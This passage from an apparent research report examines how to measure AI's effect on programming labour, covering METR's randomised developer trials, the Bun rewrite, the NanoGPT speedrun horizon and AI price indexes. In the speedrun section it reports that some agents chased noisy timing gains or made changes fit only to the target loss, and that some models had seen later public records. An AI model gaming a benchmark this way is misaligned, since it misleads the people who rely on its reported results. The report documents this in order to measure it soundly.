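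They examined two generations of tools in most detail. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. The agents in the table below write and edit code while the programmer supervises. A commit is a saved set of edits, a repository holds one project, and a release is a numbered version for users. The estimates apply to weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The last column converts the agent results into labour per unit, assuming developers worked the same hours as before.

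| Unit of output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents | Implied fall in hours per unit with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 88% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 65% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 52% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 40% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 20% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 17% |

The same kind of tool appears to save 88% of the labour or 17%, depending on the unit. The conversion is rough because the researchers averaged percentage changes across developers and did not observe hours. The sample for releases is also much smaller. Even so, a forecaster who measured output in lines of code would get a very different picture of AI progress from one who counted releases.

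Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If output at one stage rises by a factor *G* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by

*G*′ = [*θG*ᵖ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where the exponent p is *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

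Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily more code can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Starting with 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files and, after four more steps, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figures were 1.51 and 1.10. The match is close, but it is not an independent test, because the researchers chose *θ* and *σ* to fit these same results.

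The value of *σ* implies a ceiling. Even an unlimited supply of output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by a factor of only 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, if people in that next stage worked as before. More capable AI could exceed this limit by taking over the later stages too.

App stores show even less of a gain for users. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. New Chrome extensions also became more common without attracting more downloads in total. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them. They also did not cover software that companies write for internal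 use, which has no download counts.

Some of the increase in coding may not come from AI, because people tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. When the researchers applied their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, adopters were still making 23% more commits months after adopting it. If Docker does nothing for productivity, up to 23 points of the 109% increase in commits could come from developers being busier.

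Forecasters also need to know whether the gains grow because AI improves or because people learn to use it. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, which suggests that better AI caused the increase. A study by He and colleagues found that gains rose as each developer accumulated experience with the tool, but it could not separate the effect of experience from that of new models. If learning explains much of the trend, hours per task could keep falling for a while even if AI stopped improving.

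### The share of code that AI writes

Companies including Google and Anthropic have reported what share of their new code AI writes. This share is easy to understand, but as a measure of automation it depends on what the company counts. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Demirer and colleagues found that by early 2026 more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub carried Claude Code's signature, which almost certainly undercounts AI's contribution. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

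None of these shares measures the labour saved. If AI had removed 90% of the labour at that company, the same staff could have produced ten times as many pull requests, but even the raw count only doubled. People still had to decide what to build, instruct the AI and check its work. A programmer who writes the same 100 lines as before and lets an AI add 900 that nobody needed has a 90% share but has saved no labour.

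### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Large programming jobs rarely have a result that everyone can recognise as finished, but the rewrite of Bun did. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted a Rust version that behaved like the Zig version and avoided a class of memory errors that kept causing crashes. Bun already had automated tests with more than a million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they could run on both versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this a crucial enabling factor, because AI agents could keep working until the new version passed.

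Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate patterns from Zig to Rust. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. They then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, then the failing tests. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed the whole test suite on six platforms, and Sumner merged it. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

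That estimate comes to 36 staff-months, or about 5,500 hours at 152 hours a month. (The COCOMO formula gives about 1,760 staff-months even with its lowest coefficients, but that is for writing Bun from scratch.) Nobody published a total for the human hours, but Sumner says he spent most of the eleven days monitoring the agents, reading their output and correcting the process. If he worked ten hours a day, the speed-up would be about 50. After the merge, the team addressed the findings of 11 rounds of AI security review, people reviewed further fixes, and 19 known faults introduced by the rewrite were repaired. If this later work took another 500 hours, the speed-up would drop to about 9. Neither figure includes the years people spent writing the tests, without which the agents would have had no reliable way to tell when they were done.

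Both parts of the speed-up are therefore uncertain, and the source is not neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there. But the result seems solid. In July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the new version to its customers.

The Bun rewrite is less informative about ordinary programming, because translating code with an exhaustive set of tests is close to ideal work for AI. Choosing it as a yardstick would introduce a selection effect. Sumner also says his team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the thousands of hours "saved" are mostly hours that nobody would have worked.

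### Ways to hold the work constant

An investigator could write one specification, such as the library's lending tool, and pay comparable programmers to build it every year with that year's tools. This comes closest to Wright's method. Hidden tests and a few months of real use would catch bad work, and the investigator could time the checking as well as the coding. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train the same small language model ever faster, also keeps the goal fixed.

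The specification must stay secret, because AI companies may train on solutions posted online, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working one out. New people also have to build it each year, since anyone who repeats the job will be faster. A more serious problem is that writing a new program does not represent the work of maintaining old ones. The gap between 44% and 12% at He and colleagues' company suggests that a yearly rebuild would overstate the savings for programmers who work on older code.

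Following a fixed basket of job types would cover more of the real work. A group of companies could record the hours for, say, fixing a reproducible bug, adding a field to a form and moving a program to a new version of a library. They could combine the results as in a price index and update the weights each year. But the mix of jobs within a category can change. Suppose that of 100 bug fixes, 80 are easy and take 2 hours each, while 20 are hard and take 12. The average is 4 hours. With AI, an easy fix takes 15 minutes and a hard one takes 4 hours, so the average falls to 1 hour. But if engineers stop logging the easy fixes because they hardly notice them, the log contains only the hard ones and the average is still 4 hours, as if AI had saved no time. The companies would need to describe jobs before anyone starts them and log every one. Randomised trials can prevent programmers from choosing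 which jobs are done with AI.

Statisticians could also estimate what each feature of a job costs in hours. They already do this for computers, whose quality changes too quickly for a fixed basket, by estimating how much buyers pay for extra memory or speed. Economists call the method hedonic pricing. For software, the equation could be

ln(*hours*) = *b* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *δ*ₜ

where the *x*'s describe the job, for example its function points, the age of the code and the security requirements, and *δ*ₜ captures how the hours in year *t* differ from those in the first year for jobs with the same description. A *δ*ₜ of −0.5 would mean 39% less labour. This approach can compare jobs that are never repeated, which suits software better than a yearly rebuild does.

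The method works only if the description captures what makes a job hard. Lines of code can't be one of the *x*'s, because AI changes how many lines people need. If AI-assisted programs are less reliable and the equation leaves reliability out, lower quality will show up in *δ*ₜ as saved labour. A single *δ*ₜ also assumes that AI saves the same proportion of hours on every job. If hours fall by 75% for fixes and 25% for features, the estimate again depends on how the two are weighted. The method also needs thousands of jobs with recorded hours, including the hours spent on review and later repairs. Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues had such data.

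## A randomised trial of programmers with and without AI

Company records show what programmers finished with AI, but not how long the same jobs would have taken them without it. To measure the difference, METR ran a randomised controlled trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, and chance decided which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI.

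The programmers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar jobs) that they wanted to work on anyway, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. After they forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

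One issue involved a function that splits text into sentences. When a user typed "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to be done without AI, and the developer finished the repair in 24 minutes.

When AI was allowed on an issue, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time. They usually recorded their screens, sent the finished work through the project's normal review, and reported the time they had spent before and after that review.

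### Why METR assigned AI by issue

No two of the 246 issues were alike, and software has no standard unit for comparing them. Random assignment makes such a unit unnecessary because it spreads easy and hard issues evenly between the two groups, apart from chance differences. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so a fast programmer would not make only one condition look better.

Developers described each issue before the coin flip, and each issue counted once, so nobody could improve the result by writing more lines of code or splitting one pull request into three.

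Luck can still tilt a sample of this size. On raw averages, the 136 issues open to AI took 34% longer than the 110 others, but developers had also expected them to be slightly harder. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues estimated

ln(*T*) = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × ln(*F*) + *ε*

where *T* is the time an issue took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is everything else. The percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1. A *β* of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase, which is a speed-up of 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. METR (2026) puts the 95% confidence interval at 2% to 39% longer, so the data favour a slowdown but leave its size very uncertain.

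The result doesn't seem to come from careless timekeeping. On issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times developers reported and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings of work where it wasn't allowed. But they prompted no AI model in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to AI, which may differ from the effect of using it every time.

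### What the developers believed

The developers expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still thought it had. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The last column applies each figure to an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
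| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The developers were reasonably good at telling long issues from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 on issues where AI was allowed and 0.59 on the others. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. This effect is hard to notice from experience, because a developer does each issue only once and so can't compare its time with and without AI.

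Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, said in Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain this gap. Perhaps AI makes the work more pleasant without making it quicker. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. The misjudgement may also help explain the slowdown, since developers who noticed that AI made them slower could have stopped using it.

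Anyone who estimates saved labour by asking people, as AI companies have done with their own staff, could be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. The trial covered only sixteen developers using early-2025 tools, so it can't show how large the error is elsewhere.

### Why AI slowed them down

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue before discarding the changes and starting again by hand.

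These developers were also hard for AI to help because they knew their code so well. They seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they had done before. They relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as the fact that one odd-looking line was needed for the program to work with older data. So the result may not apply to new programs or unfamiliar code. In the company records studied by He and colleagues, only newer code showed a clear gain, which fits this pattern.

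Lack of practice with the tools might also explain the slowdown, and the trial doesn't settle whether it does. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more experience than that seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his issues brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

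Quality is harder to judge. The projects had strict reviewers, so developers could not save time by submitting poor work. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes per issue on fixes with AI and 9 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But METR counted only the developers' time, and the labour requirement also includes the reviewers' time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and more code needed revision after firms adopted AI agents. Their study was not randomised, but it suggests that AI can move work from the person who writes the code to the person who checks it.

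The trial's hours also don't account for faults that appear months later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that among the 22,000 developers the software company Faros AI tracks, bugs per developer had grown several times faster than individual output by May 2026.

### Earlier trials

METR's result was surprising partly because earlier trials had found that AI helps.

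- **GitHub Copilot:** Programmers wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript that had to pass tests they could see. Those with Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took about 56% less time, as Becker and colleagues summarise the result.
- **Google:** Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 of the company's engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.
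- **Three field experiments:** Among 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). If they worked the same hours, that is 21% less labour per task.

Weaker AI probably doesn't explain METR's slowdown, because most of these trials used older models than METR's developers had. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. In the first two trials, researchers set a self-contained task, so nobody had five years of experience with the code. The field experiments used real work but counted pull requests, which people can produce more of by making each one smaller. METR's study was the first independent randomised trial among those that *Vibe Coding* covers.

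### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. They submitted more than 800 issues, and METR now paid them $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but calls them an unreliable signal.

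| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The point estimates suggest that the returning developers went from losing time with AI to saving it in under a year, but both of the later intervals include zero. The trials also differ in more than the AI. Random assignment makes the two groups within one trial comparable, but it doesn't make the issues from late 2025 comparable with those from early 2025.

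The main problem was that more developers than before said they would not do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. METR was therefore missing the people who expected the most from AI. Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted certain issues because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some also failed to complete issues on which the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one completed none of them. The lower pay probably made all these problems worse.

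A developer might have ten issues, eight of them ordinary and two tedious. The ordinary ones take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it. The tedious ones take 10 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. The developer is unwilling to do the tedious ones without AI, so he or she leaves them out of the trial.

| Issues in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
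| All ten | 36 | 18.4 | 49% |
| The eight ordinary ones | 16 | 14.4 | 10% |

(METR's method averages logarithms, which gives a short issue as much weight as a long one. It would find a saving of about 33% for all ten issues, and still 10% for the eight.)

A year later, AI has improved enough that two of the ordinary issues take 24 minutes each instead of 1.8 hours. The developer withholds those as well. AI now saves 57% of the hours on the full list, but the trial still shows a saving of 10%. A forecaster who relied on the trial would conclude that AI had stopped improving. The same error arises when the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to take part.

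METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which issues AI will help with most. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's overall effect, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If their guesses about individual issues were no better than chance, leaving issues out would cause little bias. But a developer can misjudge AI's average effect and still recognise a job that it would shorten from 20 hours to 2.

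It is unclear which way other problems bias the results. Some developers said that whether they could use AI affected the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Others chose different kinds of work because they had agents. If someone took up a task only because AI made it easy, the hours saved on it may be worth little. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately in a survey about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a developer's team or managers would find useful).

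### Whose hours count when agents work in parallel

Agents also made it harder to tell how long an issue took. In the first trial, developers spent little time waiting for AI. An agent may work for much longer before it needs attention, and developers in the second trial often did something unrelated in the meantime. They told METR that this made it difficult to report their hours.

Suppose a developer has three issues that would each take 90 minutes without AI. The developer gives each one to a separate agent, switches between them, and finishes all three after two hours. That is 40 minutes of human work per issue, a speed-up of 2.25 times. But if the developer times each issue from start to finish, each takes 120 minutes, which looks like a 33% slowdown.

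The second calculation, which gives the labour requirement, is easy here because the developer did nothing else during those two hours. If the developer had also answered email and reviewed a colleague's code, someone would have had to divide the time among the three tasks, and switching between them would probably have slowed all three.

Researchers could avoid dividing a developer's minutes between issues by allowing or forbidding AI for whole days or weeks and counting everything the developer finished. But they would then have to compare one week's output with another's, and they lack a unit for doing so. They don't need one when they assign AI by issue.

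### Trials when working with AI is normal

Trials that include a group without AI are still possible for some purposes. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, since people may accept a few days without AI more readily than several months. It could also randomise AI use by person rather than by issue, so that each participant either always or never works with AI. Participants would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join. The trial would also need more participants, because differences in speed between programmers would no longer cancel out.

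Even willing participants may be out of practice at programming without AI. One developer compared going back to it with crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A trial with such participants would correctly measure how much today's programmers depend on AI, but it would overstate how much the labour required has fallen since programmers worked without it.

Some methods don't need a group working without AI. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR examined whether 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code could be used to set an upper limit on the productivity gain. This approach lacks the protection of random assignment.

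Researchers can keep that protection by comparing a new AI model with an older one. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. It randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours of active human time, which excludes the hours an agent works unattended. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

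This design removes the main reason for refusing, because everybody gets AI, and the task is fixed, so participants can't withhold tasks. Repeating the trial with each new model could also show a trend. If people with the next model needed 5 hours to match what Fable 5 users achieve in 8, that would be a further speed-up of 1.6, or about 2.9 in total over Opus 4.6. Multiplying the two speed-ups assumes the advantage is the same at every level of performance, which may not hold when later improvements are harder to find.

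The total would still be a comparison with Opus 4.6, not with the time humans take without AI. At least one trial in the series would need a group without AI to connect the two. The pilot also covers a single task with a result that can be scored by timing, so it provides little evidence about work like that of the open-source developers, where a reviewer has to judge whether the code is good enough.

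## The cost of improving one fixed program

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in as little time as possible. Every entrant must use eight Nvidia H100 AI chips and reach a loss of 3.28 on a sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Entrants may change nearly everything else about the training program. A better program reaches the target loss in fewer seconds, so improvement can be measured without a unit of software output.

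The first program took about 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, 38 contributors had set 82 records and brought the time below two minutes, according to METR (2026). The record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes.

Entrants rerun the current record program on their own hardware, and the time their new program saves there is subtracted from the official record, so a faster machine doesn't help anyone set a record. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds. The entrant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the record program and 86.22 seconds to run the improved one, a saving of 0.52 seconds, so the new official record was 85.58 seconds.

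### The human cost of a 1% gain

These records show how much faster the program became, but not how much work that took. METR estimated the work to compare people with AI agents. In earlier tests, agents had done better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve the program by the same amount. Above that budget, a person gets more improvement for the money.

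METR first estimated how many hours people spend to cut the training time by 1%. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that they had spent 142 hours on six of their records, which cut the time by 9.8% in total, or 1% for every 14.5 hours. METR also had an AI model, Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind each recent record from its code and discussion. This gave about 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates for those six records added up to 37% less than the contributors' own. Correcting for this gives 10 × 1.58, or about 16 hours per 1%.

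METR valued the time at $150 an hour, which corresponds to a salary of $300,000 a year for a junior AI researcher. The labor cost of a 1% gain is then 16 hours × $150 = $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It left out computing costs because they were small. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 in total on their records.

### What the agents achieved

METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the 78th record, a program from March 2026 that took 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including model fees and chip rental for experiments. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because every agent had 32 H100s available throughout.

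If *g*(*x*) is the percentage gain an agent has made after spending *x* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the value of *x* at which

*g*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, so at that budget the agent and a person would both have gained about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5.2 and one other model had smaller horizons, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 at about $250,000, or 1,650 hours.

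The horizon is larger than the amount an agent saves. Suppose an agent gains 0.6% for its first $500 but only 1% in total after $2,500, while a person would need $1,500 to gain 0.6% and $2,500 to gain 1%. The agent's horizon is $2,500, but by that point it has saved nothing. Stopping the agent at $500 would have saved $1,000.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress during their runs. But training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will appear to improve the program even if every variant is equally good. If the measured times of 100 equally good variants have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the fastest will on average look about 0.5 seconds faster than a typical one, which is 0.6% of the training time. METR therefore did more than 40 reruns of each solution claimed to be an improvement. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared,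 while Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

Some of the remaining gains would not have helped the contest. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge into the official program, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, which the agent came up with by timing each step. Other changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss, were so specific to the target that they would probably not work elsewhere.

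### Weak points of the estimate

The horizon depends heavily on the human cost, which METR calls highly uncertain. It recalculated the results for two other values:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. At the lowest human cost, GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it relies on an assumption about what the agent would have done with more money.

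The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500, because most of the work goes into ideas that fail. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and one worked. The interviews include failures that led up to a record, but not the hours of people who tried and never set one. The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors said he spent on general thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two reported for each of the six records. Counting such time for everyone would roughly double the cost of a 1% gain.

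Gains might also get harder to find as the record falls. Economists often model this by assuming the effort needed for each 1% gain is proportional to *A*^*β*, where *A* is the speed already achieved. With *β* = 1, doubling the speed would double the hours per 1% gain. METR found that these hours hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, so *β* was close to zero. It found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

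The cost had not been constant earlier. Before the 19th record, a 1% gain cost only about $200, because contributors could borrow techniques that other researchers had already worked out. An earlier METR review (2026) of the first 77 records found that borrowed ideas had made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. The estimate leaves out the hours that went into the borrowed ideas, just as the shoe factory's records left out the hours spent making lasts.

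Later records also undermine the assumption that progress is smooth. The record fell from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds in a single step, and Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a time of 6.7 seconds that October. His program uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of what tends to follow each phrase in the training text, and gives the model the most common continuations as hints. At 16 hours for each successive cut of 1%, getting from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds should take about 2,800 hours, which is more than METR's estimate for the first 82 records combined. It is also less clear that the goal has stayed fixed, because although the required loss is the same, a model that can use a table built from 37 billion tokens (words or parts of words) is arguably a different product from one without it.

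AI models may also have seen the answers, because the records are public. METR initially started some agents from a five-minute record set in November 2024, but did not use these runs as evidence after finding that models knew about later improvements. None of the models showed knowledge of records after the 78th.

### Newer models and other tasks

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the latest models METR tested, and newer ones do much better on a related contest. Entrants in that contest can change little besides the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training, and they are scored on training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports how much of the gap to the human record each of 18 models closed. Fable 5 closed 82%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%. Fable 5 also worked for much longer, 8.7 days compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.5. But it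 was already ahead after 24 hours, at 3,010 steps compared with 3,180 for Opus 4.8 and 3,234 for GPT-5.5. Those 24 hours may have cost different amounts for each model, so this comparison gives no expenditure horizon.

On some tasks a horizon may no longer exist. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run research experiments, compared models with human experts. On four tasks, Opus 5.5 got better results than the experts for less money at every budget observed, so their curves of results against spending never crossed. METR had expected this eventually, and suggests that in such cases researchers report what an agent spends per 1% gain, as they already do for people.

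Much research is now done by people and agents working together, but neither result shows how much labour AI saves in this case. METR's time horizon covers only agents working alone, and its trial with open-source programmers showed that people can be slower with AI than without it.

### The price of a given level of performance

Instead of asking how much improvement a budget buys, researchers can fix the standard of performance and ask how fast its price falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and the repair of real software faults. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the cheapest price on offer, then estimated

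log(*price*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *performance* + *β*₂ × *t*

where *performance* is a rescaled benchmark score and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast the price falls for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. A set of questions that cost $100 to answer at a given level of accuracy would have cost $10 to $20 a year later. The estimate for software is the least certain because it rests on only 19 models.

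Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and produced more text while reasoning. That doesn't necessarily make AI more expensive relative to people, since newer models can also do longer jobs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time. It finds that this percentage has not risen as the models have improved.

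In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall in prices. He built a hedonic index from 21,024 posted prices, using benchmark scores to measure quality. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price over time, as many official price indexes would, shows a fall of only 7%, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu's result differs from Gundlach and colleagues' main result partly because theirs covers only the best-value models, while his index covers the whole range on sale.

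The choice of months can reverse the trend. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall in Zhu's index. From January to July 2026 the index rose by about 5%, although that rise is within the margin of error.

The evidence is weaker still for the price per completed task, which is closer to what a customer pays for. A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs many of them. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, but he had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The margins of error on all his estimates include zero, so the data do not show whether the price per task rose or fell. The data also cannot be used to test the thirteenfold annual fall since 2023 that Emberson and Roodman report, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models used to estimate that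 trend.

### What money adds to hours and what it hides

Hours alone make an agent look free once nobody has to work on the task. Money also counts the chips and the AI fees. The earlier formula for the labour requirement extends easily to cover them:

*total cost* = *F* + *w* × [*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*]

Here *F* is the cost of the AI and its computing, *w* is the hourly wage, and the part in square brackets is the labour requirement. Suppose an AI succeeds on half of the ten-hour market reports, with one hour of instructing and checking for each. At a wage of $50 and an AI cost of $10, a report takes 6 hours of labour on average and costs $310. A better model succeeds 90% of the time but costs $30 to run, which cuts the labour to 2 hours and the total cost to $130. If the price of that model then falls to $3, the total cost drops to $103 but the labour requirement stays at 2 hours. Changes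 in AI prices are therefore an unreliable measure of how much labour is saved.

A total in dollars also depends on the wage assumed. *TasteVal* values an expert's time at $119 an hour instead of METR's $150, which would reduce the human cost of a 1% gain on the speedrun from $2,400 to about $1,900 without changing the 16 hours of work. The price assumed for computing can be just as arbitrary. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 hours of chip time to beat a human baseline by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. That time would cost $35,000 at TasteVal's rate of $2.50 an hour, but the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle, so its cost was probably much lower.

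## METR's time horizon, which ranks tasks by human time

The NanoGPT speedrun tests AI on a single program, while METR's time horizon covers software work ranging from a three-second question about file names to projects that would take an expert days. METR ranks these tasks by human-alone time, the time a skilled person needs without AI, so it doesn't need a unit of software output. It then finds the point in this ranking at which an AI agent fails half the time. The result is given in hours, but it measures how difficult the tasks are, not how many hours AI saves.

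### Timing people and running the models

The first version, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are difficult AI research problems that take eight hours each. These five tasks give an idea of the range:

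| Human-alone time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the program |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

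METR recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of experience. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in 2 hours and another in 8 counts as a 4-hour task. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

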